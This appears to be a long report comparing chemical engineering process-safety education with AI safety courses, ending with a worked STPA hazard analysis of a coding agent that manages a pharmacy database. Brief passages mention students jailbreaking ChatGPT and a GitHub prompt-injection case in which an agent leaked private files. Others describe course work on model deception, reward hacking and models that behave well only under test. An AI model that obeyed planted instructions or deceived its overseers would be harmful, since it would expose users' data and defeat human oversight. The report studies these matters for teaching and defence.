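The owners had several chances to discover the danger. One of them, a chemist, had tested the process in a one-litre glass reactor, but never above 193°C, six degrees below the temperature at which the second reaction starts. The test reactor needed no cooling, but this was misleading because a small vessel loses heat much faster for its size than a large one. Three of the first ten full-size batches overheated unexpectedly. T2 changed the recipe each time instead of looking for the cause, and announced commercial success after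 the eleventh batch. At batch 42 it made the batches a third larger, with no recorded analysis of the risk. The explosion happened during batch 175.

A consultant had advised T2 to do a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), but the board found no evidence that anyone did. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design part by part and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. For T2's reactor, combining "no" with "cooling water flow" would have led the team to ask how hot the mixture could get. The owners did not know, and the board thought a thorough HAZOP would probably have shown them that they needed tests to find out.

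### From the accident to a requirement

The board found that the root cause was T2's failure to recognise the hazard. Both owners had relevant degrees and experience in the chemical industry, though not with reactive processes like this one. One, a chemical engineer, sat on his university's advisory board for the chemical engineering curriculum. The board concluded that most American chemical engineering degrees did not specifically teach students to recognise or manage reactive hazards.

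This was a bold conclusion to draw from one company and a sample of curricula. The board also cited a 2006 survey of safety teaching, but it had not asked about reactive hazards. T2's owners had apparently ignored a consultant who told them to do a HAZOP, so a lecture many years earlier might not have persuaded them either.

The case for better education is stronger because the engineer's own knowledge was one of the few safeguards for workers at a plant like T2. T2's process fell outside the main federal rules on chemical accidents. The board had earlier studied 167 serious reactive accidents and found that more than half involved chemicals those rules did not cover. It had recommended extending the rules, but regulators had not fully done so.

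The board addressed all three of its recommendations to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and ABET, the body that accredits engineering and computing degrees in the US. AIChE proposes the criteria for chemical engineering degrees and ABET approves them. The criteria already required degrees to teach students to apply science to the design, analysis and control of processes. In 2011, ABET added "including the hazards associated with these processes", as quoted in Harding, Harding and Montagna's *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety*. The board had asked only for reactive hazards to be covered, but the new wording covered other process hazards too. The board's chairman called AIChE's response "outstanding", according to ISHN's *College chemical engineering curriculum toughened up thanks to CSB, AIHcE* (2012).

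A department could satisfy the new clause with a few lectures, because the clause does not specify a course, a number of hours or a method. But it puts hazards in the same sentence as design, so a lecturer who teaches reactor design cannot easily leave hazards to the ethics course.

### Teaching materials came first

By 2011, lecturers already had materials and training to help them teach safety. In 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people within days, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety was founded the following year. *The 2023 Timepoint in the Development of Process Safety Education* (Ford, Dahm and colleagues, 2025) describes the teaching support that followed. In 1989, industrial sponsors began offering workshops where lecturers could hear from practitioners, tour plants and learn how to teach safety. In 1990, the center published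 a free book of safety problems that lecturers could set as homework in their existing courses. The first suitable undergraduate textbook, Crowl and Louvar's *Chemical Process Safety*, appeared at about the same time. In 1992, the center started the SAChE programme, which produced 70 teaching modules and grew from 37 member universities to more than 100.

When ABET changed its criteria, a lecturer with no background in safety could already get a textbook, homework problems and some training. But these materials had not led most departments to require a safety course. In 2006, 17 years after the first workshops, only about a fifth of the departments that answered a survey had one.

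### What happened to the number of courses

Four surveys asked chemical engineering departments whether they required a course in process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center in Texas did the first two, Shaeiwitz and Abubakr reported the third, and Ford and colleagues did the fourth.

| Year | Programmes that answered | Share with a required safety course |
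|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21% |
| 2012 | 106 | 27% |
| 2014 | 81 | 37% |
| 2023 | 95 | 44% |

The samples differ because Ford and colleagues included Canada, advertised in newsletters and wrote personally to lecturers they knew. More than half of the respondents taught process safety themselves, and people who teach a subject are more likely to answer a survey about it. Departments that neglect safety may therefore be missing from the results.

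The Chemical Safety Board reported that 11 per cent of departments in the 2006 survey required safety teaching, but Ford and colleagues give 21 per cent for the same survey. The board divided by all 180 departments that received the survey, and Ford and colleagues divided by the 102 that replied. Both figures represent about 20 departments. The lower figure is right only if none of the departments that failed to reply had a required course. On the same assumption, and again out of 180 departments, the 42 programmes that described a required course in 2023 would be 23 per cent. That is about twice the 11 per cent for 2006, so the increase is probably real.

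It is harder to say whether the accreditation change caused the increase. The share was already rising before the change could have had much effect, and there was no comparison group because the new clause applied to every accredited programme at once.

Surveys of individual courses address the board's original complaint more directly. In 2010, a quarter of responding departments covered reactivity hazards in their courses on reaction kinetics, where students learn how fast chemical reactions go. In 2020, 68 per cent of such courses covered them. This looks like a large improvement, although the first survey counted departments and the second counted courses. In 2010, before the change, 74 per cent of the responding departments already covered safety and runaway reactions in these courses. The teaching may therefore have been less deficient than the board believed, since a runaway reaction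 destroyed T2's reactor.

### A separate course or part of every course?

Chemical engineering lecturers have argued for 30 years about whether safety should have its own course. In 2023, 46 per cent of programmes taught safety only within other courses, 22 per cent only in a required safety course, 22 per cent in both, and the remaining 10 per cent in neither.

Ford and colleagues asked what level students were expected to reach in 19 areas, including hazard identification, risk analysis and emergency response. They used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning from remembering and understanding, through applying and analysing, to evaluating and creating. A student at the lowest level can explain what a HAZOP is, a student at the middle level can carry one out, and a student at the highest level can judge whether somebody else's is good enough.

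| How the programme teaches safety | Programmes | Average graduating class | Respondents who taught process safety | Expected level of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only within other courses | 44 | 55 | 12 of 44 | Lowest |
| Only in a required course | 21 | 77 | 19 of 21 | Middle |
| Both | 21 | 83 | 17 of 21 | Highest |

It makes sense that programmes with both expected the most, because they have more time. Ford and colleagues were surprised that programmes without a separate course expected the least, since any department can set high expectations. In all three groups, programmes expected students to learn hazard identification and hazard analysis most deeply, and codes and standards least.

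These are the respondents' expectations, and nobody tested the students. Someone who teaches a safety course knows what it demands and may describe it generously. Where safety is spread over many courses, the respondent often taught only some of them and may not have known what colleagues required. A department that cares about safety may also create a course and set high expectations, in which case the course would not be the reason for the expectations. To compare the arrangements properly, researchers would need to give students from each kind of programme the same unfamiliar plant and count the hazards they found.

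Lecturers reported practical problems both with and without a separate safety course. Twenty-four respondents without one said it was difficult to fit safety into the core of the degree, and one had already had to cut about 15 credits from the curriculum. Another felt that safety sometimes seemed "just 'added'" to courses. Those with a separate course did not know when to teach it. Early in the degree, students do not yet understand the equipment, and by the last term they have already done most of their design project.

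Staffing is also a problem. Many lecturers have never worked in industry, and one respondent wrote that most lecturers "are not eager to teach such a course" and that most students find it boring. Crowl, one of Ford's co-authors, says complaints about staffing have not changed since 1990, despite the free materials and workshops.

Inexperience also limits what students can do with the methods. One lecturer described students who could not think of any way for liquid to flow backwards through a pipe. They had learned the equations for flow, but these do not cover failed pumps or valves left open. A guide word such as "reverse" prompts students to consider backward flow, but they still have to know what could cause it.

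The University of California, Davis has tried a compromise. White (2026) reports in *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* that safety used to be concentrated in one fourth-year design course. First-year students now write an essay about an accident, explaining which safeguards failed and what someone should have done. In the fourth year, students do a small HAZOP in one course and another on their own design project, usually on the part that the instructor considers most dangerous. Halfway through the project, while they can still change the design, they must report how they have made it safer. Health and safety count for 10 per cent of the final report's marks. About half the students also take a safety elective.

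In both years that White examined, more than 95 per cent of first-year students gave at least an acceptable account of the accident, the failed safeguards and what should have happened. The students' own instructors marked the essays, and there was no comparison with students who had learned about safety another way. Writing about a known accident is also easier than finding a hazard that has not yet hurt anyone.

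### What computing students know

Nobody seems to have surveyed safety courses in computing in the same way, but two studies in *IEEE Transactions on Education* looked at students' knowledge. *An Investigation of Knowledge Gaps of Graduate Students Regarding Safety-Critical Systems Development* (2021) reports a controlled experiment in which computer science graduate students wrote safety requirements. The researchers measured how well the students understood the tasks, how accurate the requirements were and how much effort the work took. They concluded that most of the students did not know about safety engineering, and called for basic safety concepts in computer science curricula.

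For *Reliability and Safety Engineering for Safety-Critical Systems in Computer Science*, Singh (2021) interviewed 21 practitioners from ten organisations about what they expected of the people they hired to build safety-critical systems. Singh then interviewed graduate students in India and Brazil to test their knowledge of reliability and safety. Most of the students knew less than recruiters considered essential.

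The two studies agree, and the first is the stronger evidence because its students had to produce something. But those students had not learned the subject, so the experiment can only confirm that they did not know it, not measure how much teaching would help. They also came from various engineering disciplines, which makes it difficult to blame computing degrees in particular. Singh's practitioners recruit for specialised jobs, so their expectations are a poor guide to what every programmer needs.

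A little teaching may be enough to narrow the gap. The students in the Stuttgart experiment, most of them in information technology, wrote usable requirements after a few hours' training. The computer science graduates in the other experiment may have lacked an introduction to the subject more than they lacked ability.

### What computing degrees have to teach

For reviews in 2026–27, ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) require every bachelor's degree in computing to cover security, privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society. Graduates must be able to make informed judgements based on legal and ethical principles. Computer science degrees must also include at least 40 credit hours of subjects such as algorithms, programming languages and operating systems. The criteria for these degrees do not mention hazards or system safety.

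Security is the required subject closest to safety, and the two overlap when an attacker could hurt someone. Cybersecurity degrees must also teach risk, systems thinking and "adversarial thinking", which means considering what an attacker might do. But T2's reactor and the Mars Polar Lander failed without an attacker. A student taught only to look for attackers has no particular reason to ask what happens when a nurse misreads a label.

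ABET has been preparing separate criteria for degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar terms in their titles. The October 2025 draft requires at least 42 credit hours of AI and lists seven fundamental topics, the last of which is "Ethics and responsible AI". ABET's computing commission approved a later version in July 2026. *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026), from CSAB, the society that leads on computing criteria, shows a useful change that requires graduates to be able to evaluate AI-based solutions as well as design and implement them. The final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027 if approved.

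A lecturer could reasonably teach hazard analysis under either "responsible AI" or "evaluate", but another could satisfy the same criteria with a lecture on fairness and a lab on measuring accuracy. The chemical engineering clause is also vague about how much to teach, but it ties hazards to design, analysis and control. An equivalent for AI might add the six words "including the hazards associated with them" to the requirement that graduates design, implement and evaluate AI-based solutions.

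The new criteria would also miss most students who go on to build AI systems, because many of them take ordinary computer science degrees. ABET is considering a proposal, announced by CSAB (2026), to make responsible use of AI a required topic in all accredited computing degrees, with a decision due in autumn 2027. "Use" could mean that students should check code they get from a chatbot, which is AI literacy for users. It need not include the hazards of systems they build for other people.

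Departments also take advice from CS2023, the curriculum guidelines of the Association for Computing Machinery, the IEEE Computer Society and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. These list the ethics and social effects of AI among the topics every computer science student should study, but a department can ignore the guidelines without penalty.

A lecturer can teach hazard analysis without waiting for any of this. ABET already requires a major project in every computer science degree, and students could analyse the hazards of their own project halfway through, as they do at Davis. This would not need an extra course or a change in the criteria. The lecturer would have to choose the projects with some care, because students would find fewer hazards in one that recommends films than in one that recommends drug doses.

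### Investigators, licences and the new AI laws

Accreditation matters less in computing than in chemical engineering. It is voluntary in the US for both, but many well-known computer science departments do without it. Programmers also don't need a licence, unlike reactor operators. The American organisation that sets licensing exams for engineers introduced one in software engineering in 2013, but withdrew it in 2019 because so few people took it. Even a well-written safety clause in ABET's computing criteria would therefore leave out many students.

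Lawmakers have begun to impose duties on AI companies instead. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Both laws mainly address extreme harm and would probably not have required OpenAI to report the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

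These reports may not give lecturers anything to teach. California exempts them from its public records law, though it must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. By contrast, when the Chemical Safety Board investigated T2, it interviewed employees, ran 12 laboratory tests based on the company's recipe, asked what the owners had studied and published the results. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates an independent investigator to do this for AI incidents, so somebody else would have to notice if the same gap in engineers' education contributed to several of them.

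The EU has come closer to regulating education directly. Article 4 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, taking into account what the staff already knew and whom the systems would affect. The duty, which began to apply in February 2025, fell on employers, not universities, and the article did not mention hazard analysis or set an exam. A company could comply by giving an engineer quite different training from a clerk who uses a chatbot. That flexibility is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether either has learned enough. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the companies' duty with a requirement that the Commission and member states encourage such training.

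The institutions behind chemical safety are not secure either. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, reported that the Trump administration had asked Congress to abolish the board. The spill occurred when a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Washington state in May 2026. Abolishing the board would affect teaching as well as investigations, because 89 per cent of the departments with a required safety course in 2023 used its videos of accidents. Some lecturers find the videos too general, and one complained that they typically show only what a company did wrong. If the board closed, departments could keep using the existing videos but would need another source for future accidents.

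## What do AI safety courses in computer science teach now?

Accreditation rules do not require computer science departments to teach AI safety, but several universities now offer it as an elective. *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026) reviews public syllabi from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon and finds a common pattern. Students learn how models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness (whether a model still answers correctly when its input changes slightly) and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intended). They also do some evaluation, in which they design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies.

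Tan and colleagues call their selection illustrative, but most of the courses taught in 2025 and 2026 fit the pattern reasonably well. Students in most of these courses analyse a model, whereas Leveson's students at MIT analyse a power grid or a blood bank.

### Courses about models

The autumn syllabus for CS120 at Stanford (2025) covers how developers turn human preferences into rewards for training, how data affects a model, how researchers study what happens inside a model (interpretability), and how attackers get round its safeguards (jailbreaks). Two guests from OpenAI spoke about AI and mental health. Students take weekly quizzes, review two classmates' projects and complete their own, which counts for a third of the grade. The project can be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so students can choose one that doesn't involve looking for hazards.

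Course content can change within a year. Stanford's 2024 course included a guest lecture on decision making in safety-critical applications (Stanford, 2024), but the 2025 schedule does not. Both years include a guest lecture on validating AI systems.

The course at IIT Kharagpur (2026) in India is more technical. Its 17 topics include jailbreaks, watermarking and "unlearning" (removing something a model learned in training). Two exams make up 60 per cent of the grade, two programming assignments 25 per cent and attendance 15 per cent.

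Singapore Management University's undergraduate course *AI Safety* teaches students to attack AI systems and to evaluate and reduce their risks. The evaluation covers robustness, bias, privacy and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). Such a list helps students check for known problems but does not prompt them to look for others.

The University of Tübingen in Germany offered *AI Safety* (2026) to master's students last summer, with weekly lectures and exercises. According to its announcement, the course focuses on large language models and on agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails. The announcement does not list specific topics.

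In autumn 2025, Boaz Barak taught Harvard's first AI safety course, *CS 2881R* (2025), a graduate seminar for students who could already follow proofs and train a neural network. Much of the work was reproducing failures that researchers had published. For the midterm, students recreated a result from one of five papers and added a small variation, such as a different model. In most weeks, a group also presented an experiment. The one planned for the session on deception was to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals lead a model to lie. One of the final projects listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) page examined how a model can pick up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them.

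This is good practice in studying failure, because students have to produce the failure themselves and find out when it stops happening. But they start with a failure that someone else has described, while a hazard analyst starts with a product and has to work out which failures could hurt somebody.

While planning the course, Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he wanted to learn from aviation, car and drug safety. None of the published session titles mentions these industries, although the security session included defence in depth, the principle that Pendley and Saleh teach with oil platforms.

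MIT students can join *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by the student organisation MIT AI Alignment. It has no work outside the meetings. One week covers threat models, which are accounts of how serious harm could come about, for example through bioterrorism, cyberwarfare or AI systems that seek power. These resemble the list of losses at the start of an STPA, but they concern society as a whole rather than a particular product. Nobody grades the participants, so the programme cannot show what they learned.

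### Hazard analysis at Carnegie Mellon

In 2018, a safety course at the University of Glasgow already included an assignment on assessing the risks of machine learning for the managers of organisations affected by it. Students could use fault trees, a version of FMEA or a method of their own.

Carnegie Mellon University now teaches hazard analysis in *Machine Learning in Production*, a course on building products that contain learned models. The latest version (2026) gives more attention to risk management and agents than earlier ones did. Students need some experience of machine learning and programming, but none of software engineering. The lecturers publish their slides, assignments and textbook for other universities to use.

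The main lecture on hazards, *Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), teaches students to treat every learned model as an unreliable component that will eventually make a mistake. Students must then make the product safe anyway, as an engineer would with a valve that sometimes sticks.

Students learn the remedies before the analysis. One remedy is to have a person approve the model's decisions, and another is to limit the model to actions that someone can undo. A guardrail is a fixed limit outside the model, such as a maximum toasting time for a toaster that uses a model to decide when the bread is done. A separate, simpler program can check the model's commands and override dangerous ones. Designers can also isolate the model so that its mistakes do not spread. The cautionary example is the USS Yorktown, a warship that could not move for three hours in 1997 after invalid data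 in a database crashed its whole network.

For the analysis, students imagine a driverless train that uses cameras and a learned model to decide when to close its doors. They begin with a shortened form of STPA:

1. List everyone with a stake in the train, including people who live near the tracks.
2. Write down what each of them values, such as arriving on time or not getting hurt.
3. Turn each value into a loss, such as an injury in the doors.
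4. Turn each loss into a requirement, such as "the train shall not trap people between the doors".
5. Look for reasons why the train might violate the requirement.

A fault tree then helps with the last step. The top event is the violated requirement, and students look for causes among the system's specifications and its designers' assumptions. If the doors close whenever the model detects nobody, one wrong prediction is a minimal cut set by itself. If the designers add a door edge that senses resistance and reopens the door, a passenger gets trapped only when both the model and the door edge fail, which adds an AND gate to the tree. Students also draw a tree for a website that features AI-generated music and must not promote lyrics that denigrate minorities. They must include at least one cause that involves the model and one that does not, which stops them from blaming the model for everything.

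Kaestner and Vasilescu do not ask students to calculate probabilities, and they discuss why calculating them is especially hard for software. FMEA and HAZOP appear only on bonus slides, which include some extra HAZOP guide words for learned models.

In the shortened STPA, students list stakeholders and losses but skip the steps that make the method distinctive: drawing the control structure and going through the four kinds of unsafe control action. Kaestner and Vasilescu mention the fuller approach briefly near the end. The Stuttgart students who did well with STPA had used the whole method, so their results are not evidence for the shortened one.

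The lecture also leaves little time for hazard analysis, which takes up about 40 of roughly 100 main slides. If each slide took equally long, that would be about half an hour of an 80-minute lecture, exercises included, compared with half a day per method in Stuttgart.

A later lecture returns to the subject. The accompanying textbook chapter, Carnegie Mellon University's *Safety*, explains how to trace a model's mistakes forwards to hazards and hazards back to their causes, and introduces safety cases. The chapter treats accuracy and robustness as reliability, and warns that developers often concentrate on them and neglect safety. By that standard, much of what other AI safety courses teach is reliability. The distinction is useful, but a company that trains a general model has good reason to work on the model itself, because it cannot analyse every product that other companies will build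 with it.

Individual assignments count for 35 per cent of the grade, a group project for 30, midterms and optional participation for 25, and labs for 10. This breakdown does not show how many marks depend on hazard analysis. For the project, teams build and run a film recommendation service for a million users. This is good training in keeping software running, but a film recommender has few hazards to analyse. A team could analyse the train doors as an extra exercise without building them.

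### A course without programming

Tan and colleagues also designed a course for a science and engineering university in Japan. They had found that Japanese courses tended to emphasise ethics and general literacy, with less practice in testing AI systems. The course met for three and a half hours a week for seven weeks, and 35 students took it in 2024. It was mainly for graduate students, but exchange undergraduates could join.

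The course included no programming. Students learned the basics of machine learning in the first two weeks, then moved on to alignment, and heard three invited talks. In the fourth week, each team of five or six presented a kind of failure, such as a chatbot's false statements, and sketched how they would test for it and reduce the risk. Attendance counted for 20 per cent of the grade, this presentation for 30 per cent, and a final presentation and report for 50 per cent.

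For the report, each team wrote a plan that identified risks, the people affected and the possible harms. The teams then proposed tests, defined what would count as success, and justified their remedies. This resembles a hazard analysis, although the published course plan does not include FTA, FMEA or STPA. Without such a method, students depend more on thinking of the right risks unprompted.

At the end of the course, 19 students answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 16 (84 per cent) said they had at least somewhat achieved the goal related to ethics and safety reasoning.

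This is weak evidence that the students could reason about safety. Only about half the class replied, and satisfied students may be more likely to answer a voluntary survey. The true share could be anywhere from 46 to 91 per cent, depending on how many of the 16 students who did not reply had achieved the goal. The class also took no survey at the start, so some students may have arrived with the skills they reported at the end.

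The main problem is that people cannot count the hazards they have overlooked, and a reply from every student would not solve it. A student who found three of ten hazards may feel as confident as one who found nine.

The answers also look suspiciously alike. Students answered separate questions on machine learning fundamentals, the range of applications, and ethics and safety, and on each one 16 were positive, one was neutral and two said they had not achieved the goal at all. Tan and colleagues see this as a sign that confidence in safety reasoning kept pace with technical knowledge, but students may have been giving their general opinion of the course.

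One team's project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. That is impressive, but it is little evidence of how well the other six teams did. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give quizzes before and after the course or have the reports graded blind, and they plan to strengthen both kinds of assessment. The reports would be a good place to start, because independent graders could count the risks each team found and missed.

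Harvard's evidence also consists of student opinions. In the official course evaluation (2025), the 35 students who rated the course overall gave it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. They evidently liked the course, which is a result at the first of Kirkpatrick's four levels, reaction.

### Five skills compared

Safety-critical engineering courses teach at least five skills useful to someone building an AI product. Students learn to find hazards before they cause an accident, and to draw the system boundary by deciding which people, machines and software belong in the analysis. They also learn to take account of users and organisations, argue from evidence that a system is safe enough, and learn from incidents. The table lists the closest match to each skill in each course's public materials.

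| Course | Finding hazards in advance | Drawing the system boundary | Users and organisations | Arguing from evidence | Learning from incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Deliberate attempts to make models misbehave | Model problems and wider system problems | Mental health, human–AI interaction, governance | Validation and evaluation | Some news articles |
| Harvard | Experiments that provoke known failures | None listed | Emotional reliance, content policies | Tests of whether models follow their specifications | None listed |
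| IIT Kharagpur | Types of jailbreak | None listed | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| MIT AI Alignment | Threat models | Monitoring and control of a model | Governance and liability | Evaluations and audits | None listed |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Early steps of STPA, fault trees | The model as one part of a product | Stakeholders, human oversight | Safety cases | A few accidents and security flaws |
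| Tan and colleagues | Risk analysis in the final report | How deployment affects failures | People affected, governance | Test plan with criteria for success | A type of failure for the midterm |

Carnegie Mellon's course comes closest to the older engineering courses, but the comparison favours it because its lecturers publish detailed slides and a textbook, while Kharagpur's public page gives each topic a single line. Where a course is marked "None listed", the lecturer may still mention the subject. For example, a lecturer teaching jailbreaks at Kharagpur may well spend ten minutes on a real incident.

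A syllabus is also open to interpretation. Tan and colleagues write that students in Princeton's seminar do coding projects that replicate or extend safety research, but their table rates the seminar's technical practice as "limited". Readers cannot tell from a syllabus how long the class spends on a topic, what earns marks, or whether students can apply a skill to an unfamiliar system.

Learning from incidents has the fewest entries, which is probably a real gap. Leveson and the lecturers at Georgia Tech spend whole classes on past accidents. Such classes would be hard to miss in a schedule, but none of the AI safety courses lists a session in which students reconstruct how a particular AI system came to harm people.

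The table would look different if its skills came from AI research. Students at Harvard and in the MIT group learn about reward hacking and about models that deceive the people overseeing them, which Leveson's students had no reason to study. Kaestner and Vasilescu tell their class that the reasons for a model's mistakes "barely matter", because the product has to withstand them anyway. That approach works well for a camera that misses a passenger, but less well for a model that behaves properly only while someone is testing it.

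### AI literacy courses

Students outside computer science are more likely to meet these subjects in an AI literacy course. In the most widely cited definition, Long and Magerko (2020) describe AI literacy as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, communicate and collaborate with it, and use it as a tool. According to *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026), they list 17 competencies, grouped by what AI is, what it can do, how it works, how people should use it and how people perceive it. AI failure appears mainly as something a user should watch for.

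The same is largely true of the AILit framework for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the OECD published as a draft in May 2025. Pupils learn to judge whether to accept, revise or reject what an AI system produces. They also consider bias and describe a model's intended users and limitations, which is a small step towards thinking like a designer. Neither framework includes a structured method for finding hazards, which developers need more than users do.

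Shehu's course at George Mason University goes further than most. It has no prerequisites, and up to 40 undergraduates a semester, mostly from outside science and engineering, learn to build and test AI systems. They train simple image classifiers and study which parts of a picture influenced the result. For the midterm, teams run an experiment on how chatbots reason, which is meant to teach them that a fluent explanation can be wrong. For the final project, they build something that uses AI, review its ethics, privacy and security at every checkpoint, and defend it before outside evaluators.

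Shehu analysed the students' work at four stages and found that it progressed from intuition to technically grounded designs with safeguards. This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it comes from what students produced. But Shehu designed the course, taught it and coded the work herself. The tasks also changed between stages, and if a final project requires a security review, students will mention safeguards whether or not they would have thought of them unprompted in the first week.

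Gogovi (2026), in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research*, surveyed students before and after a 13-week course at Lehigh University. The course teaches them to decide how much to check based on how a tool fails. Chatbots often invent references, so students check every one. When a tool extracts facts directly from papers, they check a sample of about a quarter. This is sensible risk management because students check more where errors are more likely.

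Students' confidence in detecting such inventions rose by 1.45 standard deviations, which is very large for a course, but Gogovi did not measure whether they actually got better at it. A lecturer could easily test this by giving students a list of real and invented references in the first week and a different list of equal difficulty in the last, then counting their mistakes.

Among the courses Shehu reviews, a 14-hour course for older secondary school students by Kong, Cheung and Tsang came closest to testing skill. They assessed students before and after the course and found that the students had become better at applying AI concepts to real problems. This suggests that such gains can be measured, but applying a concept is different from finding a hazard. None of the evaluations of the university courses described here tested whether students found more hazards in an unfamiliar AI system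 after the course than before.

### The AI Policy Module

In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) wanted to give computer science students practice in turning principles and rules into technical decisions, which general AI literacy courses don't offer. Their module has three lectures and an assignment, and they tried it in a graduate course on computing ethics. Students discuss how technology can favour some groups over others, study biased facial recognition and hiring software, and compare AI policy in the US, the EU and China. "Policy" here includes companies' own rules, such as those on what a chatbot may talk about.

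For the assignment, groups of two or three students could either make a model follow an ethical principle or get around a model's existing safeguards. They also had to propose a policy to prevent the harm. All 18 groups chose to attack a model, probably because it was much easier than improving one. Most used ChatGPT and tried to make it produce offensive language or advice on illegal activities. Not every attempt worked. Some students were surprised by how hard it was, and others by their own success. Either experience probably teaches students more about the limits of safeguards than a lecture would.

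Weichert and colleagues surveyed 44 students before the module and 30 afterwards. Responses to six of the 14 statements about ethics and policy showed a statistically significant change. Students worried more about the effects of current AI and felt better able to discuss regulation with friends. The two clearest changes were in support for governments and companies doing more to protect users and to protect society. Oddly, students also became slightly more likely to agree that governments already regulated AI adequately, though most still seemed to doubt it.

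The results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Weichert and colleagues compared the later answers with the average from the first survey as if that average were exact, although it came from only 44 students. They also did not match each student's answers across the two surveys, so part of the change may come from differences in who filled in each survey.

Students' confidence in applying ethical principles to their own AI work did not change significantly, nor did their confidence in putting AI policies into practice, which was the skill the module was supposed to develop. The assignments had the same weakness. Some groups proposed specific measures, such as a filter that checks a model's answers before the user receives them, but many wrote little more than that the model should not give such answers. In STPA, that would be a safety constraint, and the students would still have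 to work out what could violate it and who or what would enforce it.

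## Can the same hazard analysis be applied to a learned system?

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands as well as write text. It is a good system for trying the steps that many students on the AI Policy Module left out. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers let such agents act with little oversight and accept the risk that one will delete files by accident.

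### An STPA on a coding agent

A hypothetical company delivers repeat prescriptions and keeps patients' addresses and orders in a live database. A developer gives an AI agent tasks in plain English, and the agent writes database commands to carry them out. Each command goes to a permissions gate, an ordinary program with fixed rules. The gate runs the command, refuses it, or holds it for a second employee, the reviewer, to approve or reject.

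Three losses are enough to start with:

- L1: a patient comes to harm because medicine is late, missing or wrong.
- L2: someone reads medical records they have no right to see.
- L3: the company cannot trade.

The hazards that could lead to them are:

- H1: the live database has missing or wrong orders (L1, L3).
- H2: the staff who pack the medicine cannot use the live database (L1, L3).
- H3: patient records are somewhere outsiders can read them (L2).

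"The model makes a mistake" belongs further down, among the causes, as "brake failure" did for the car, though a student might want to add it here.

H3 resembles a real case on GitHub. According to Doshi and colleagues, an attacker planted instructions that led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing code are both normal tasks for a coding agent, but doing one after the other caused the harm.

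The control structure for the pharmacy has four controllers, all of which act on the database directly or through each other:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gives the agent tasks, sets the gate's rules | The agent's report |
| Agent | Sends database commands to the gate | Results and refusals |
| Permissions gate | Runs, refuses, holds or cancels a command | The command, the database's name, the results |
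| Reviewer | Approves or rejects a held command | The command and the agent's explanation of it |

The last column shows that the developer and the reviewer learn about the database only through the agent, so if the agent has misunderstood the data, they will probably misunderstand it too.

Here is one unsafe control action of each type:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The reviewer does not reject a deletion when it includes orders that patients still need | H1 |
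| Wrong situation or amount | The agent sends a command to delete every order when its connection leads to the live database | H1 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The gate cancels a very slow command only after the packing staff have lost a morning's access | H2 |
| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The agent stops converting quantities from packs to tablets when it has converted only half the orders | H1 |

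After the last of these, a "2" in the database could mean two packs or two tablets, and nobody could tell which.

The analyst then works out how each action could happen. For example, a reviewer might fail to reject a harmful deletion. Suppose the developer has asked the agent to remove duplicate orders. Some patients need two packs a month, which the database stores as two identical rows. The agent mistakes the second row for a duplicate and writes a command that would delete 340 such rows. The gate holds the command, and the reviewer reads the agent's explanation, "removes 340 duplicate orders", which is what the developer wanted. She has already approved 60 requests that day and approves this one too, so the patients get half their medicine.

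The model made a mistake there, but the orders can be lost even if it makes none. Suppose the developer asks the agent to empty the test copy of the database so that she can load fresh data. The day before, a colleague investigating a fault pointed the name "test" to the live database and forgot to change it back. The agent sends the correct command for the task. The gate holds deletions only if the database's name is on its list of live databases, and "test" is not on the list, so the gate runs the command, which deletes every live order. As with the Mars Polar Lander, each part did what its designers intended.

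Nobody had thought to require the agent to look at the data before deleting it. Perhaps a careful agent should do so, but looking might not have helped, because test copies often contain realistic orders.

### What a test of the model would miss

Suppose the company tests the agent on 1,000 tasks with a practice database, and it damages the data in one of them. If developers give it 200 similar tasks a week, they can expect a mistake about every five weeks. With a model ten times as reliable, they can expect one about once a year. These figures are useful for mistakes like the duplicate orders, but they don't measure the risk of emptying the real database. The same command would have counted as a success in a practice database, so a model with a perfect score would still have deleted the orders.

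Most of the safeguards that follow from the analysis are outside the model. The gate could read an identifier stored in the database instead of a name in a settings file. The reviewer could see a sample of the affected rows, taken straight from the database, including the dose each patient needs. The database could hide deleted rows for 30 days before erasing them. The company could keep backups that the agent's account cannot reach, and practise restoring them. The packing staff could get an alert when the next day's orders fall far below normal.

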